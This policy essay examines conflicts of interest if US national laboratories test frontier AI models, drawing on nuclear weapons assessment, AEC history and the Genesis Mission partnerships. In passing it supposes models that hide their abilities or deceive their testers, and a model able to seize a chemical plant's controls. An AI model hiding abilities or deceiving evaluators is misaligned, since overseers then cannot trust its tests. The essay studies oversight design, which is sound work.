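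Consortia are harder to deal with because the clause defines an affiliate by control. Texas A&M is one of three members of the team that runs Los Alamos, and a university with a third of the influence may not control anything. DOE could still act under *970.0905 Organizational and consultant conflicts of interest*, which requires contracts to restrain dealings between the people who run a laboratory and the contractor's parent organisation. The restraints must cover the parent's access to the site, technical information and other advantages of the contract. In practice, they should stop a Texas A&M professor from learning about a developer's unreleased model through a colleague at Los Alamos.

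Universities also own shares. The University of California's large pension fund and endowment almost certainly include stock in Alphabet and Microsoft. This conflict is remote, because a bad test result would have to move the share price noticeably to matter, and the university's investment staff have no authority over scientists at Livermore. Nearly every large institution has the same problem, and it would be unreasonable to disqualify them all.

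The contractors have little to gain from any particular model but more to gain from DOE's goodwill, because DOE decides whether they keep their contracts and often funds their research. For example, the University of California helps run three national laboratories, and its San Diego campus leads one of the new Genesis projects. A contractor might therefore be more afraid of upsetting DOE than of upsetting OpenAI.

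### The laboratory's conflict

The laboratories have used developers' models for several years. In January 2024 Microsoft and Pacific Northwest announced that they had used AI to screen 32 million candidate materials for a new battery. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put its reasoning models on Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer, where researchers from all three weapons laboratories share them.

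In February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried out frontier models on problems from their own fields. According to Shapiro's *OpenAI and U.S. Department of Energy Formalize AI Collaboration*, the scientists gave OpenAI structured feedback to guide its development of models for science. Anthropic also took part. One day of feedback probably doesn't count as substantial involvement in developing a product. A year of weekly meetings with OpenAI to improve a model's physics might count, and DOE would need to set the limit before anyone asked the team involved to test the model.

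In July 2025, Congress gave DOE $150 million for its laboratories to build "transformational artificial intelligence models" with industry, according to CSIS. The law also calls for self-improving models that would learn from the laboratories' discoveries and then help design the next experiments. A laboratory that supplied the data and computers for such a model would be one of its developers.

Dependence on a company's model can bias testers even if no one orders them to change their results. Suppose 400 scientists at a laboratory use a developer's model every day, and a test suggests that the model hides its abilities. If the laboratory reports this, the developer may withdraw the model for months while it looks for the cause. That would disrupt the scientists' work, so they might urge the testers to run the test again.

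Daily use also has advantages for testing. Weapons scientists who rely on a model to check their calculations have a strong reason to find out whether it deceives them, and they may notice faults that an outsider would miss in a two-week evaluation. This helps more with tests of reliability and scheming than with tests of whether the model would assist a terrorist, because a model that would do so can still be useful to a scientist with a clearance.

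### Laboratories as builders of risky models

A laboratory could also create the danger it is supposed to test for. In November 2024, three researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security advised DOE about this in response to FASST, the department's AI plan before the Genesis Mission. They were worried about models that could help recreate extinct viruses or design new ones capable of starting a pandemic (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024, *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science*).

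They would leave most biological data open. They want DOE to protect data only if it concerns a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that someone could modify to do so, and describes a dangerous property, such as how the pathogen spreads, evades immunity or resists treatment. The structure of a plant enzyme would meet neither condition, while measurements of which mutations help a bird flu virus infect mammals would meet both.

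Hanke and colleagues recommend that DOE withhold its resources from models likely to create pandemic-level risks. If the department thinks the benefits of such a model are great enough, it should go through a formal process before allowing the work, keep the model secret and protect it from theft. They also recommend against publishing weights that someone could retrain on dangerous data, even if the published model is harmless.

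Genesis now supports a lot of biology. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a project at San Diego that will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold for training models. The team hopes to engineer hardier crops and useful microbes. Another project, at the University of Washington, will build tools for designing enzymes. Neither project appears to involve dangerous viruses. But a team with other data could apply similar methods to viruses, and DOE would then be funding the model, supplying the computers and deciding whether the result was safe.

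Openly published models need the most care. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page that the department keeps updating, lists a Genesis Open Models Initiative that began in August 2026. If one of the laboratories trains a model for open release, a different institution should test it. CAISI could do most of the testing and borrow biologists from a laboratory that had no part in the project.

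### The department's conflict

DOE has put its reputation behind AI through the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). More than 15 federal agencies are contributing (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). A report that a leading partner's model was dangerous would be awkward for a department trying to persuade scientists to use AI widely.

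The formal ties began with memoranda that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, among others, had signed with the Department of Energy by 18 December 2025 (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). According to Reuters (2025), Nvidia agreed to provide computing platforms and models for simulation, and Microsoft and Google agreed to provide cloud services and AI tools. OpenAI's memorandum covers sharing information and exploring joint work. It doesn't authorise any particular project, so the details most relevant to conflicts of interest will be in later agreements.

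On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, its partner group, had committed more than $800 million, including computing credits, access to models and direct funding. All 17 laboratories belong to the consortium. The $2.4 billion pledge, which came less than three months later, included $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.

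The $2.4 billion is about eight times the $293 million that DOE offered in its main Genesis competition. The comparison overstates the companies' spending, because a credit with a list price of $100 may cost a developer much less to provide. But the credit is worth close to its list price to a laboratory that would otherwise have to buy the computing.

DOE also required large teams to include an industry partner when applying for the $293 million, and Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 awards. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 of those projects, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a team led by Idaho National Laboratory that hopes to halve the time needed to develop a reactor, according to Nuclear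 News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). Most of the partners are not frontier developers, so these awards give the laboratories a general interest in AI's success more than an obligation to OpenAI or Google.

The planned Scientific Superintelligence Lab would bring DOE closer to AI developers. It is a project of a DOE office, not an 18th national laboratory. According to DOE's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, staff would gather data from the 17 national laboratories, train open-source models on it, explore building a laboratory where AI runs the experiments, and share data and co-author research with leading AI companies. The plan doesn't include testing frontier models for danger. If the project goes ahead, DOE will co-author research with companies whose models its laboratories may also evaluate.

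Darío Gil's two jobs are perhaps the clearest sign of the department's conflict. As Under Secretary for Science, he oversees the Office of Science and its ten laboratories, and he also directs the Genesis Mission. Zhang reports that Gil has rejected claims that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission. His two roles also mean that if Oak Ridge or Argonne reported a bad finding about a Genesis partner, it would go up to the official responsible for keeping that partner. The weapons laboratories answer to NNSA, which has its own under secretary, so their findings would reach the Secretary of Energy by a different route.

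The department's interests could also lead it to judge a developer too harshly. Anthropic signed a memorandum in December 2025, but by June 2026 the company was missing from the Department of Energy's list of Genesis partners, which still included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The reason may have been President Trump's order in February to stop using Anthropic's technology. By October Anthropic was contributing to Genesis again. If a DOE laboratory had published a harsh assessment of Claude that spring, Anthropic could reasonably have wondered whether politics had influenced it.

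Moving the work to NIST would reduce the department's conflict of interest but not remove it. NIST (2026) announced on 4 August that it was joining the Genesis Mission through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure. CAISSI is a separate part of NIST, but its director still reports to the agency's head. NIST does, however, have much less at stake in the programme than DOE.

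### A dangerous finding about a partner

These interests could affect a report. Suppose Oak Ridge receives an unreleased model on 1 March, with 30 days of exclusive government access. The developer has pledged $200 million in credits to Genesis and has a CRADA with the laboratory. On 12 March the testers find that the model can take over the control system of a chemical plant with very little human help.

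The report can be late even if everyone acts in good faith. The testers spend four days repeating the result. The laboratory needs three days to check the report for classified and export-controlled information, and DOE's site office takes three more. Headquarters takes five days because the finding is sensitive. The developer then gets five days to remove trade secrets. These steps take 20 days in total, so the report is ready on 1 April, a day after the exclusive access ends.

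| Who | How they could delay the report | What they might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory managers | Ask for more tests | Access to the developer's models, and the research under the CRADA |
| Operating contractor | Put pressure on the laboratory's director | DOE's goodwill and possibly part of the fee |
| DOE headquarters | Order another review | A Genesis partner and $200 million in credits |
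| Developer | Dispute the method or claim trade secrets | Sales, or months of delay to a product |

The developer has by far the most money at stake, but it also has good reasons to want to know the finding. A chemical accident caused by its model would cost more than a late release. The developer would probably start on a fix as soon as the testers told it, so the laboratory should tell it early but not let it decide when others find out.

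People outside the department might wait a long time to learn of the finding. The 2024 memorandum doesn't legally oblige DOE to brief NIST, and Congress might learn of it in an annual report. If the work took place under the CRADA, the laboratory and the developer could have agreed to protect commercially sensitive data from public release for up to five years, by which time the model would have been obsolete for four years.

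The testers could go to DOE's inspector general, and DOE's rules protect contractor employees from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the public. But few people want to risk their careers over a disagreement about timing, and most of the delays in this example would look reasonable to an investigator.

### The case for trusting the laboratories anyway

Supporters of the laboratories can fairly reply that other testers have worse conflicts. Battelle and the universities are non-profits, and they earn nothing when a developer sells more subscriptions. Royalties from a laboratory's inventions have to go back into research, education and similar work there. Private verifiers would depend on developers for their income.

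The non-profit argument doesn't cover every laboratory, because Honeywell is a for-profit company, and so are three of the four organisations behind Livermore's contractor. The argument is still mostly right about incentives. Bechtel and BWX Technologies make their money from engineering and nuclear work, so whether one chatbot beats another would hardly affect them.

Dedicated institutes also have conflicts of interest, because a developer that dislikes their reports can stop sharing its models, and an institute without access to frontier models has almost no work left. A large institution with many sources of funding can better withstand losing a developer's cooperation. Oak Ridge, for example, would still have its neutron, isotope and supercomputing programs.

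Having several partners also reduces the conflict of interest. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI compete with one another, and DOE has little reason to protect one at the others' expense. OpenAI's pledge is about 8 per cent of the $2.4 billion, so if OpenAI left over a bad test result, Genesis would lose useful credits but would survive.

Rivalry between developers gives less protection when a finding applies to all of them. If a laboratory discovered that all the leading models could deceive their testers, publishing the result would embarrass every partner and damage the case for using AI throughout American science. Alignment research aims to discover problems like this, so DOE's conflict probably matters more there than in tests of a single model.

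### Which remedies would work

The usual first step is a firewall, in which a laboratory puts its testers in a separate group, with their own manager and computers, and forbids them to discuss results with colleagues who work on partnerships. This would protect a developer's secrets quite well but do less for the testers' independence, because both groups would answer to the same laboratory director. It would also separate the testers from the colleagues who know the model best, at laboratories already short of AI researchers.

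Recusal works well for individuals. DOE could extend the CRADA rules to every evaluation, so that nobody tests a model from a company in which they or their families own shares. It could also bar testers from taking a job with that developer for a year afterwards, though this would make recruitment even harder.

Recusing whole laboratories would be impractical. All 17 belong to the Genesis consortium, and all the leading American developers have been partners in Genesis at some point. The three weapons laboratories share OpenAI's models on Venado, so a strict rule would leave nobody to test OpenAI's next model on weapon design. The rule would have to apply to teams instead, so that weapons designers who had never worked with OpenAI could do the test even if others at Los Alamos used its models every day.

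Having two laboratories test a model blind can expose pressure as well as mistakes. Suppose each laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of failing to report a real danger. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that something stops both at once, such as an instruction from headquarters. Each laboratory then fails for its own reasons in one ninth of the remaining cases, which keeps its total at 20 per cent. The chance that both fail is

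0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11,

or 11 per cent, nearly three times as high.

The choice of laboratories therefore matters. Los Alamos and Livermore are the natural pair for nuclear weapons, but the University of California helps to run both, and both answer to NNSA. Their tradition of reviewing each other's weapons work may make up for this. Outside nuclear weapons, DOE has more choice. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest share a parent organisation, Battelle, so Oak Ridge and Argonne would be a better pair for a cyber test. CAISI would be an even better second tester because DOE can't give it orders.

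Hiding the developer's name from the testers would be useful but is hard to do. A coordinator could call the models A and B and remove any mention of the company from their instructions, but models often reveal who made them, and experienced users recognise their style. The coordinator could learn more by giving each laboratory an altered model with a known dangerous ability, without saying so, and seeing whether the laboratory reported it. This would show whether bad news reached the top of the department, and how long it took.

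Separate funding would protect testers from a partner's withdrawal. Congress could give evaluation its own budget, which DOE could not move to Genesis, or give the money to CAISSI, which would spend it at the laboratories, choose the tests and receive the results. DOE would still have to approve the work, but its clause on outside sponsors lets it approve a "master scope of work", a detailed description of routine work, in advance. Tests that fit the description can then start without another approval, so nobody at headquarters could block them because of whose model was being tested.

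Publication rules should apply before testing begins. Hanke and colleagues want DOE to set measurable danger thresholds in advance and decide what happens if a model exceeds them. Otherwise, if a partner's model scored 62, someone could then set the threshold at 65. The laboratory could publish most of its thresholds and methods beforehand, along with its ties to the developer and any waivers from DOE.

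The results are harder to publish in full. Hanke and colleagues warn that detailed results on biological models could become "misuse roadmaps" for attackers, and that even a short statement that a model helps with weapons might attract malicious users. A laboratory might have to publish only a grade for each kind of danger and give the details to officials with security clearances. Outsiders couldn't check the grade, but they would know that a test was done and when it ended.

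The most useful rule for the department's own conflict would be for Congress to require a laboratory to send any serious finding to CAISSI and the relevant committees on the day it tells DOE, with secret details in a classified annex. In the Oak Ridge example, if the laboratory did this after repeating the test, CAISSI would know about the chemical plant by 16 March instead of 1 April, and would still have half of the 30 days to press the developer for a fix. Some early warnings would turn out to be wrong, so the laboratory would need to label them as preliminary. DOE could still give the laboratory a poor grade at the end of the year, but people who had read the finding would see that grade.

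## What the laboratories' earlier missions show

Congress already receives unedited reports from three national laboratories on a subject where bad news would be unwelcome. Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia judge whether the country's nuclear weapons are still safe and reliable. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense may comment on the directors' reports but must give them to the president without changes. The president must send them to Congress by 15 March. If the president misses that deadline, the directors must brief the defence committees themselves by the end of the month.

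Supporters of the laboratories can fairly cite this as proof that DOE's scientists can assess a dangerous technology and tell Congress what they find. Supporters have a weaker case when they cite the laboratories' other missions.

### Judging weapons without exploding them

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test, a Los Alamos design called Divider, on 23 September 1992. Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, counts it as the country's 1,030th in *Developing the Annual Assessment*. Someone still had to judge, without tests, whether weapons built decades earlier would work. President Clinton announced a yearly assessment in 1995, when he decided to seek a treaty banning tests, and Congress later required it by law.

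*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how Los Alamos works with Sandia to write an annual report on each weapon the two laboratories are responsible for. The reports summarise what the laboratories have learned during the year from inspecting weapons, flying them without their nuclear explosives, running simulations and investigating faults. Staff do no new experiments or calculations for the reports. They go through three drafts between March and July, while other groups look for mistakes.

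| Check | Who does it | Who hears the result |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Weapons experts from all three laboratories | The director of Los Alamos |
| Rival assessment | Four Livermore teams, one for each Los Alamos weapon | The director of Los Alamos |
| Military review | Retired civilian and military weapons experts | The commander of US Strategic Command, who writes a separate letter |

The red team reads the drafts, interviews the people who wrote them and challenges their reasoning. The Livermore teams also do their own calculations. By law they can see all the data from inspections and past explosive tests, and they can run their own experiments. The director's letter to the two secretaries, signed by 30 September, must summarise what both groups found. The director can therefore disagree with the critics' findings but can't leave them out. Wallace says nobody can change the specifics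 of the letter once it has left Los Alamos.

Rival review works partly because the two design laboratories use different computer codes and different equations for how plutonium behaves. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) reports that when the two get similar answers by different methods, both trust the answer more. When the answers differ, the laboratories look for the reason. They settled some long-standing disagreements about plutonium by checking how well each approach fitted the data.

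Sandia has no such rival in the United States, and its reviewers once missed a mathematical error in a safety feature of the system that arms and fires a weapon. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapon systems, noticed the error. The National Academies found that Sandia's reviews of weapon parts only occasionally included outside experts. A single AI institute that did all the government's testing would risk missing errors in the same way, however good its staff were.

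The directors told the National Academies that the yearly reviews succeed because neither laboratory wins or loses. No funding depends on the result. When the two laboratories competed to design a new warhead in the 2000s, each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting with officials from NNSA and the Defense Department. Both designs improved, but the experience left bad feeling and a mistrust of NNSA that remained in 2015.

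For the developer, an AI evaluation is more like that competition, because a bad result could cost it months of sales. Two laboratories that checked each other's tests of a model would have less to lose. They could probably keep the constructive tone of the weapons reviews if DOE didn't use their disagreements to decide which one got the next contract.

Reviews also take a lot of work. Each weapons laboratory takes part in about 800 a year, and roughly half involve only its own staff. In the 1990s, two teams spent several years independently examining one warhead, the W76. The laboratories found that review too cumbersome and switched to smaller ones.

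The evidence that stockpile assessment works has one large gap, because the United States has not exploded a weapon since 1992 to check whether the directors are right. Los Alamos and Livermore could agree and both be wrong. AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can run the actual model thousands of times. But weapons scientists can use well-tested physics to decide which measurements matter, while AI evaluators have no comparable theory for predicting whether a model that behaves well in 10,000 tests will behave well outside them.

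### An uplift study from 1964

Livermore also ran something close to an uplift study, 60 years before the Los Alamos biology trial. In the early 1960s American officials worried about which countries would get the bomb next, which they called the Nth country problem because nobody knew how many there would be. The laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists with no background in nuclear weapons could design a bomb from unclassified sources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

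The National Security Archive (2025) has published what DOE has declassified about the project. Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use any open literature, and the laboratory gave them unclassified computing and technical help. A committee of Livermore staff supervised them.

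The physicists and the committee could communicate only in writing, because Livermore feared that an expert who raised an eyebrow at a bad idea, or looked surprised at a good one, would unintentionally give away a secret. Modern evaluators have a similar problem when the scientists supervising a trial know the right answer. In the Los Alamos biology trial, for example, experts helped people who were stuck.

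The experiment took three years, with the physicists working part-time, instead of the one year Livermore had expected. It ended in 1967 with a design that the laboratory judged credible. Dobson and Selden briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies on their work. They didn't find out that the design would have worked until after their final briefing, at Livermore.

The experiment measured the baseline, which is what people can do with open sources alone. It couldn't measure uplift because it had no second team with extra help. The 1967 result suggests that a model could add little to the success rate of very able physicists who have three years, though it could still save them time or help less talented people.

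One team is also a very small sample. The first team Livermore tried could have succeeded even if only one in 20 such teams would. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had a good technical library and, unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

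Having a design is also far from having a weapon. Wellerstein (2012), in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment*, points out that the physicists did not have to produce the nuclear material, make the parts or risk their lives assembling the device. The Los Alamos biology trial improved on this by having people do the practical work.

The experiment supports the case for having the laboratories run nuclear evaluations. Livermore had people who could recognise a working design, and it could give the three physicists clearances, which they needed because anything they designed would be Restricted Data. No civilian institute could have run the experiment alone. But DOE still withholds the report's main conclusions and the list of what the physicists read, so outsiders can't check how the laboratory reached its verdict.

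The laboratories have no comparable history in biology. The Army, not the laboratories' parent agency, ran the US biological weapons programme, which the country gave up in 1969. A Livermore biologist grading a plan for an engineered virus would know much less about what works than the weapons designers who graded the 1967 design.

### One agency for promotion and safety

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the laboratories before DOE existed. A 1954 law required it to build weapons, encourage private companies to use nuclear power, and protect the public from that industry's hazards. Walker's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2000), argues that these jobs were in many ways incompatible and that the AEC put weapons and promotion first. Officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead in nuclear power, and that too much regulation would kill the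 industry before it had started. People make both arguments about AI today, with China as the rival.

The conflict appeared almost at once. In 1956 a group of power companies asked to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts advised that there was too little information to show the reactor would be safe there. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public.

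A later episode at the AEC's test site in Idaho is more relevant to AI because it involved test results. A reactor that loses its cooling water needs an emergency supply to stop its core from melting. By 1967 the AEC knew that if the emergency supply failed, the building around the reactor might not contain the radiation. But it diverted money from safety research on existing reactors to a new type, the fast breeder, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

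In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break that had caused the leak and never reached the core. The results were worrying, but they didn't prove that real reactors were unsafe, because the model was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways.

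The AEC tried to keep them quiet and didn't even tell the congressional committee that supervised it. At the time, the AEC's chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor, and power companies wanted faster licences. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The news came out anyway, and scientists at the laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts about the rules. The AEC then had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days, in which its own experts disagreed with one another.

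The researchers in Idaho had done their job, but the agency they worked for didn't want the results. Supporters of DOE could reply that the AEC licensed reactors, while S. 2938 would only have DOE test models and advise Congress. That difference is real, but the AEC didn't need its licensing power to hide a test result, only control of the information and a reason to keep it quiet. DOE would also control its laboratories' results, and Genesis could give it a reason to withhold them.

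Laboratory scientists could sometimes publicly criticise the laboratories' owner, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1969 two Livermore scientists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, claimed that if everyone received the radiation dose the AEC allowed, 17,000 more Americans would get cancer each year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. The AEC rejected this, and most radiation experts agreed that the two had greatly overstated the risk. Even so, in 1971 the AEC proposed limits on radioactive releases from power plants that were about 100 times stricter than the existing ones. Gofman and Tamplin were arguing from theory, though. Scientists who test a developer's unreleased model would be bound by a contract, and perhaps a security clearance, that stopped them from going public.

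The AEC's spending also showed which job it put first. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) compares the agency's spending on regulating nuclear power with its spending on developing civilian reactors.

| Fiscal year | Development and regulation together | Regulation only | Regulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $239m | $9m | 3.8% |
| 1971 | $232m | $16m | 6.9% |
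| 1974 | $386m | $54m | 14.0% |

The regulators had one laboratory of their own, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities as a whole were worth $9.7 billion. The share for regulation rose every year from 1969 to 1974, so the AEC was responding to criticism, but that share had started very small.

On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A major reason was the conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. After the 1973 oil embargo, Nixon had also wanted an agency that could license reactors faster. The NRC took over regulation, and the laboratories went to a new energy research agency, which became part of DOE in 1977.

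While writing the 1974 law, Congress also had to decide how a regulator without the laboratories would get research done. Under the original bill, the regulator would have depended on the research agency's staff or on contractors. The Senate committee wanted the regulator to have its own research managers, with full access to the laboratories. These managers could choose an experiment and have the Idaho laboratory run it, without building a second test site. CAISSI could work with the laboratories in the same way if Congress gave it the money and a legal right to use their facilities.

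Separation alone didn't make reactors safe. In March 1979 about half of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together and passed it on. Afterward, the NRC set up an office to study reports from working reactors and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which is closer to these reforms than to anything the AEC did.

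DOE has recently gone back to approving private reactors. Under a pilot programme, it aimed to have at least three new test reactors running by 4 July 2026, with the NRC only consulting (NPR, 2025). DOE officials rewrote the safety rules for the programme and shared them with the companies that had to follow them, but not with the public, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The new rules greatly reduced security and environmental protection requirements. DOE published them in February, about a month after the story appeared, and told NPR (2026) that it wanted to "ensure broad public access".

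The department may have had good technical reasons for some of the changes, since its old rules were not written for small experimental reactors built by private firms. The episode is still strong evidence that the problem of the 1970s could return. If DOE tested AI models, it might well show developers its thresholds before anyone else could comment on them.

DOE's approval may also come to count for more than Congress intended. In April 2026 the NRC proposed an easier route to a commercial licence for designs that DOE or the Defense Department had already approved, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). Regulators could similarly come to rely on an AI evaluation done for research. A future regulator with few staff might accept a model because Oak Ridge had tested it two years earlier for a different purpose.

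### Moving into biology

The laboratories have few alignment researchers, but they have entered new fields before. Their best precedent is the Human Genome Project, an effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA.

DOE's interest in the human genome came from its older work on how radiation damages genes, including studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By the mid-1980s Los Alamos housed GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, and both Los Alamos and Livermore had machines that could sort human chromosomes. In 1986 Charles DeLisi, who ran DOE's health and environmental research, proposed reading the whole genome. He began paying for early work while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, was still undecided.

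Many biologists were suspicious. David Botstein, a leading geneticist, mocked the idea as a programme for unemployed bomb-makers. Others thought such a large project would take money from smaller ones, or that NIH understood the subject better. Congress eventually funded both agencies, which agreed in 1988 to coordinate their work, and the project formally began in 1990.

NIH soon took the larger part of the Human Genome Project, and DOE provided about a quarter of the roughly $3.8 billion the two agencies spent up to 2003. In 1997 DOE combined the genome work of Livermore, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley in a single Joint Genome Institute, because each was too small to read DNA as fast as the project needed. The institute was responsible for three of the 23 chromosome pairs, about a tenth of the genome.

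This history is fairly encouraging for the laboratories. DOE saw an opportunity early, had useful machines, and stayed involved while letting a more specialised agency take the lead. The 2024 memorandum with NIST divided AI testing in a similar way. The 1997 merger also suggests that DOE would do better to put its alignment researchers in one place than to spread them over eight new centres.

The two agencies also reserved between 3 and 5 per cent of their genome budgets for studying the project's ethical, legal and social effects, so managers could not spend that money on more sequencing machines. The Department of Energy AI Act included no such reserve for alignment research. Five per cent of the bill's $2.4 billion a year would have been $120 million.

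But the genome was an easier target than alignment. Everyone knew what a finished sequence would look like, other scientists could check it, and managers could measure progress in letters per month. Nobody can say how much of the alignment problem remains. DOE also started on the genome when no company was ahead of it, and a serious commercial rival, Celera, appeared only in 1998. In AI, the developers already have most of the specialists, the best models and far more computers.

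### Lost secrets and too many supervisors

A laboratory that tests unreleased models must protect them from theft, and the weapons laboratories' record on security is mixed. In May 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that DOE's poor security had made it possible for China to obtain classified nuclear information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*. President Clinton had already asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. The board's panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, concluded in June that DOE represented "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst".

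Clinton (1999) noted in *Statement on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board Report* that the panel had only 90 days, though it did dozens of interviews and reviewed hundreds of documents. Much of the argument that followed was about whether one department could manage both secret weapons work and open science. *Science and Security at the Weapons Labs* (American Institute of Physics, 1999) describes this as a recurring topic in the report and in Senate hearings. A laboratory that hosted alignment research would face the same question, because the researchers would want to publish while their colleagues protected a developer's model weights.

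The search for spies also did harm. Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos, spent nine months in jail before trial, mostly in solitary confinement. The government then dropped 58 of its 59 charges, Lee pleaded guilty to mishandling secret data, and the judge apologised to him. Some Asian American academic groups urged scientists not to work at the laboratories. The case is a warning for any AI programme at the laboratories, because many AI researchers were born in China or have family there.

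Congress responded to the scandal by creating NNSA. The plan, from Senators Pete Domenici and Jon Kyl, put the three weapons laboratories in a partly independent agency inside DOE and limited the Secretary's control over it. Rudman's panel had endorsed this approach, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs*. NNSA opened in March 2000.

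Within three months, Los Alamos had lost and then found two hard drives containing nuclear secrets. A new agency could not fix old habits that quickly. Rudman complained that DOE had ignored his panel's advice, which included better controls on its most powerful computers, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). A developer's model weights would be as easy to carry away as those drives.

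Later reviews found that the new structure had created new problems. In 2014 a congressional panel led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, concluded that the NNSA reform had failed. DOE and NNSA had overlapping headquarters staffs, and it was often unclear who could make a decision. Officials spent too much effort checking individual transactions and too little assessing whether the laboratories were achieving their goals. The panel wanted to put the Secretary of Energy clearly in charge again and rebuild trust with the operating contractors.

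In 2015 a commission on the effectiveness of all 17 laboratories reached similar conclusions. It counted more than 50 earlier reviews over four decades, many of which had found the same faults. It wanted DOE to tell the laboratories what to achieve and leave them more freedom to decide how.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has mostly pushed for firmer supervision. It put DOE's contract management on its list of high-risk programmes in 1990, and NNSA's contracts and big projects were still on the list in 2025. In 2022 it reported that three of the seven contractors running nuclear weapons sites did not think their contracts made them responsible for checking their subcontractors' cybersecurity. That is troubling for an AI developer, because many outside firms would maintain the computers and buildings where a laboratory kept the developer's model.

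These reviews are more compatible than they seem, because a department can require five signatures for a routine purchase and still fail to check who protects a subcontractor's network. Both faults would harm AI testing. Slow approvals would delay results that developers expect within weeks, and lax security would put their model weights at risk. DOE would have to approve most of the work in advance and focus its supervision on who can access the model.

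### Assessing something that someone else built

Stockpile stewardship is the laboratories' best record as assessors, but it differs from AI testing because the three laboratories designed the weapons they assess. They have the drawings, the results of old explosive tests and, in some cases, colleagues who worked with the original designers. A laboratory that tested a frontier model would usually know only what the developer told it.

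The W80, a cruise missile warhead, shows that outsiders can overcome some of this. Los Alamos designed it, but in 2001 Livermore got the job of refurbishing its nuclear explosive. Livermore's scientists had to study the whole design and build a simulation that could reproduce the results of past tests. Los Alamos reviewed their work several times, and Livermore then took over responsibility for the explosive. The National Academies describe this as the first time a laboratory took on the continuing evaluation of a weapon it hadn't designed.

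Livermore had most of what an AI evaluator lacks. It knew how to design weapons, it had access to the full record, and the original designers had the same government sponsor and no product to sell. S. 2938 would give DOE access to developers' records, but the laboratories would still lack experience building frontier models.

An even bigger difference is that AI models change faster than warheads. A warhead changes slowly enough that last year's assessment is a good starting point for this year's. The yearly assessment starts with instructions from NNSA in January and ends with the director's letter in September. If a developer released a model on 1 January and replaced it every three months, the third version would be on sale before the letter arrived.

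Evaluators could copy part of that method by keeping a permanent file on each developer's models, repeating the same core tests on every version and spending most of their time on what had changed. This would work well for abilities such as hacking, which evaluators can easily remeasure. It would be less reliable for a model's aims, because retraining a model on one narrow task sometimes changes how it behaves in others. AI researchers often don't know where to look for such changes, whereas physicists have a good idea of where an ageing warhead is likely to go wrong.

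The nearest equivalent to rival review in AI came in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Like Los Alamos and Livermore, they had different methods and enough experience to understand each other's work. But they are competitors, they tested models that were already on sale, and either could refuse to do it again. Congress could require such reviews and have CAISSI referee them, with a laboratory handling any questions that involved Restricted Data.

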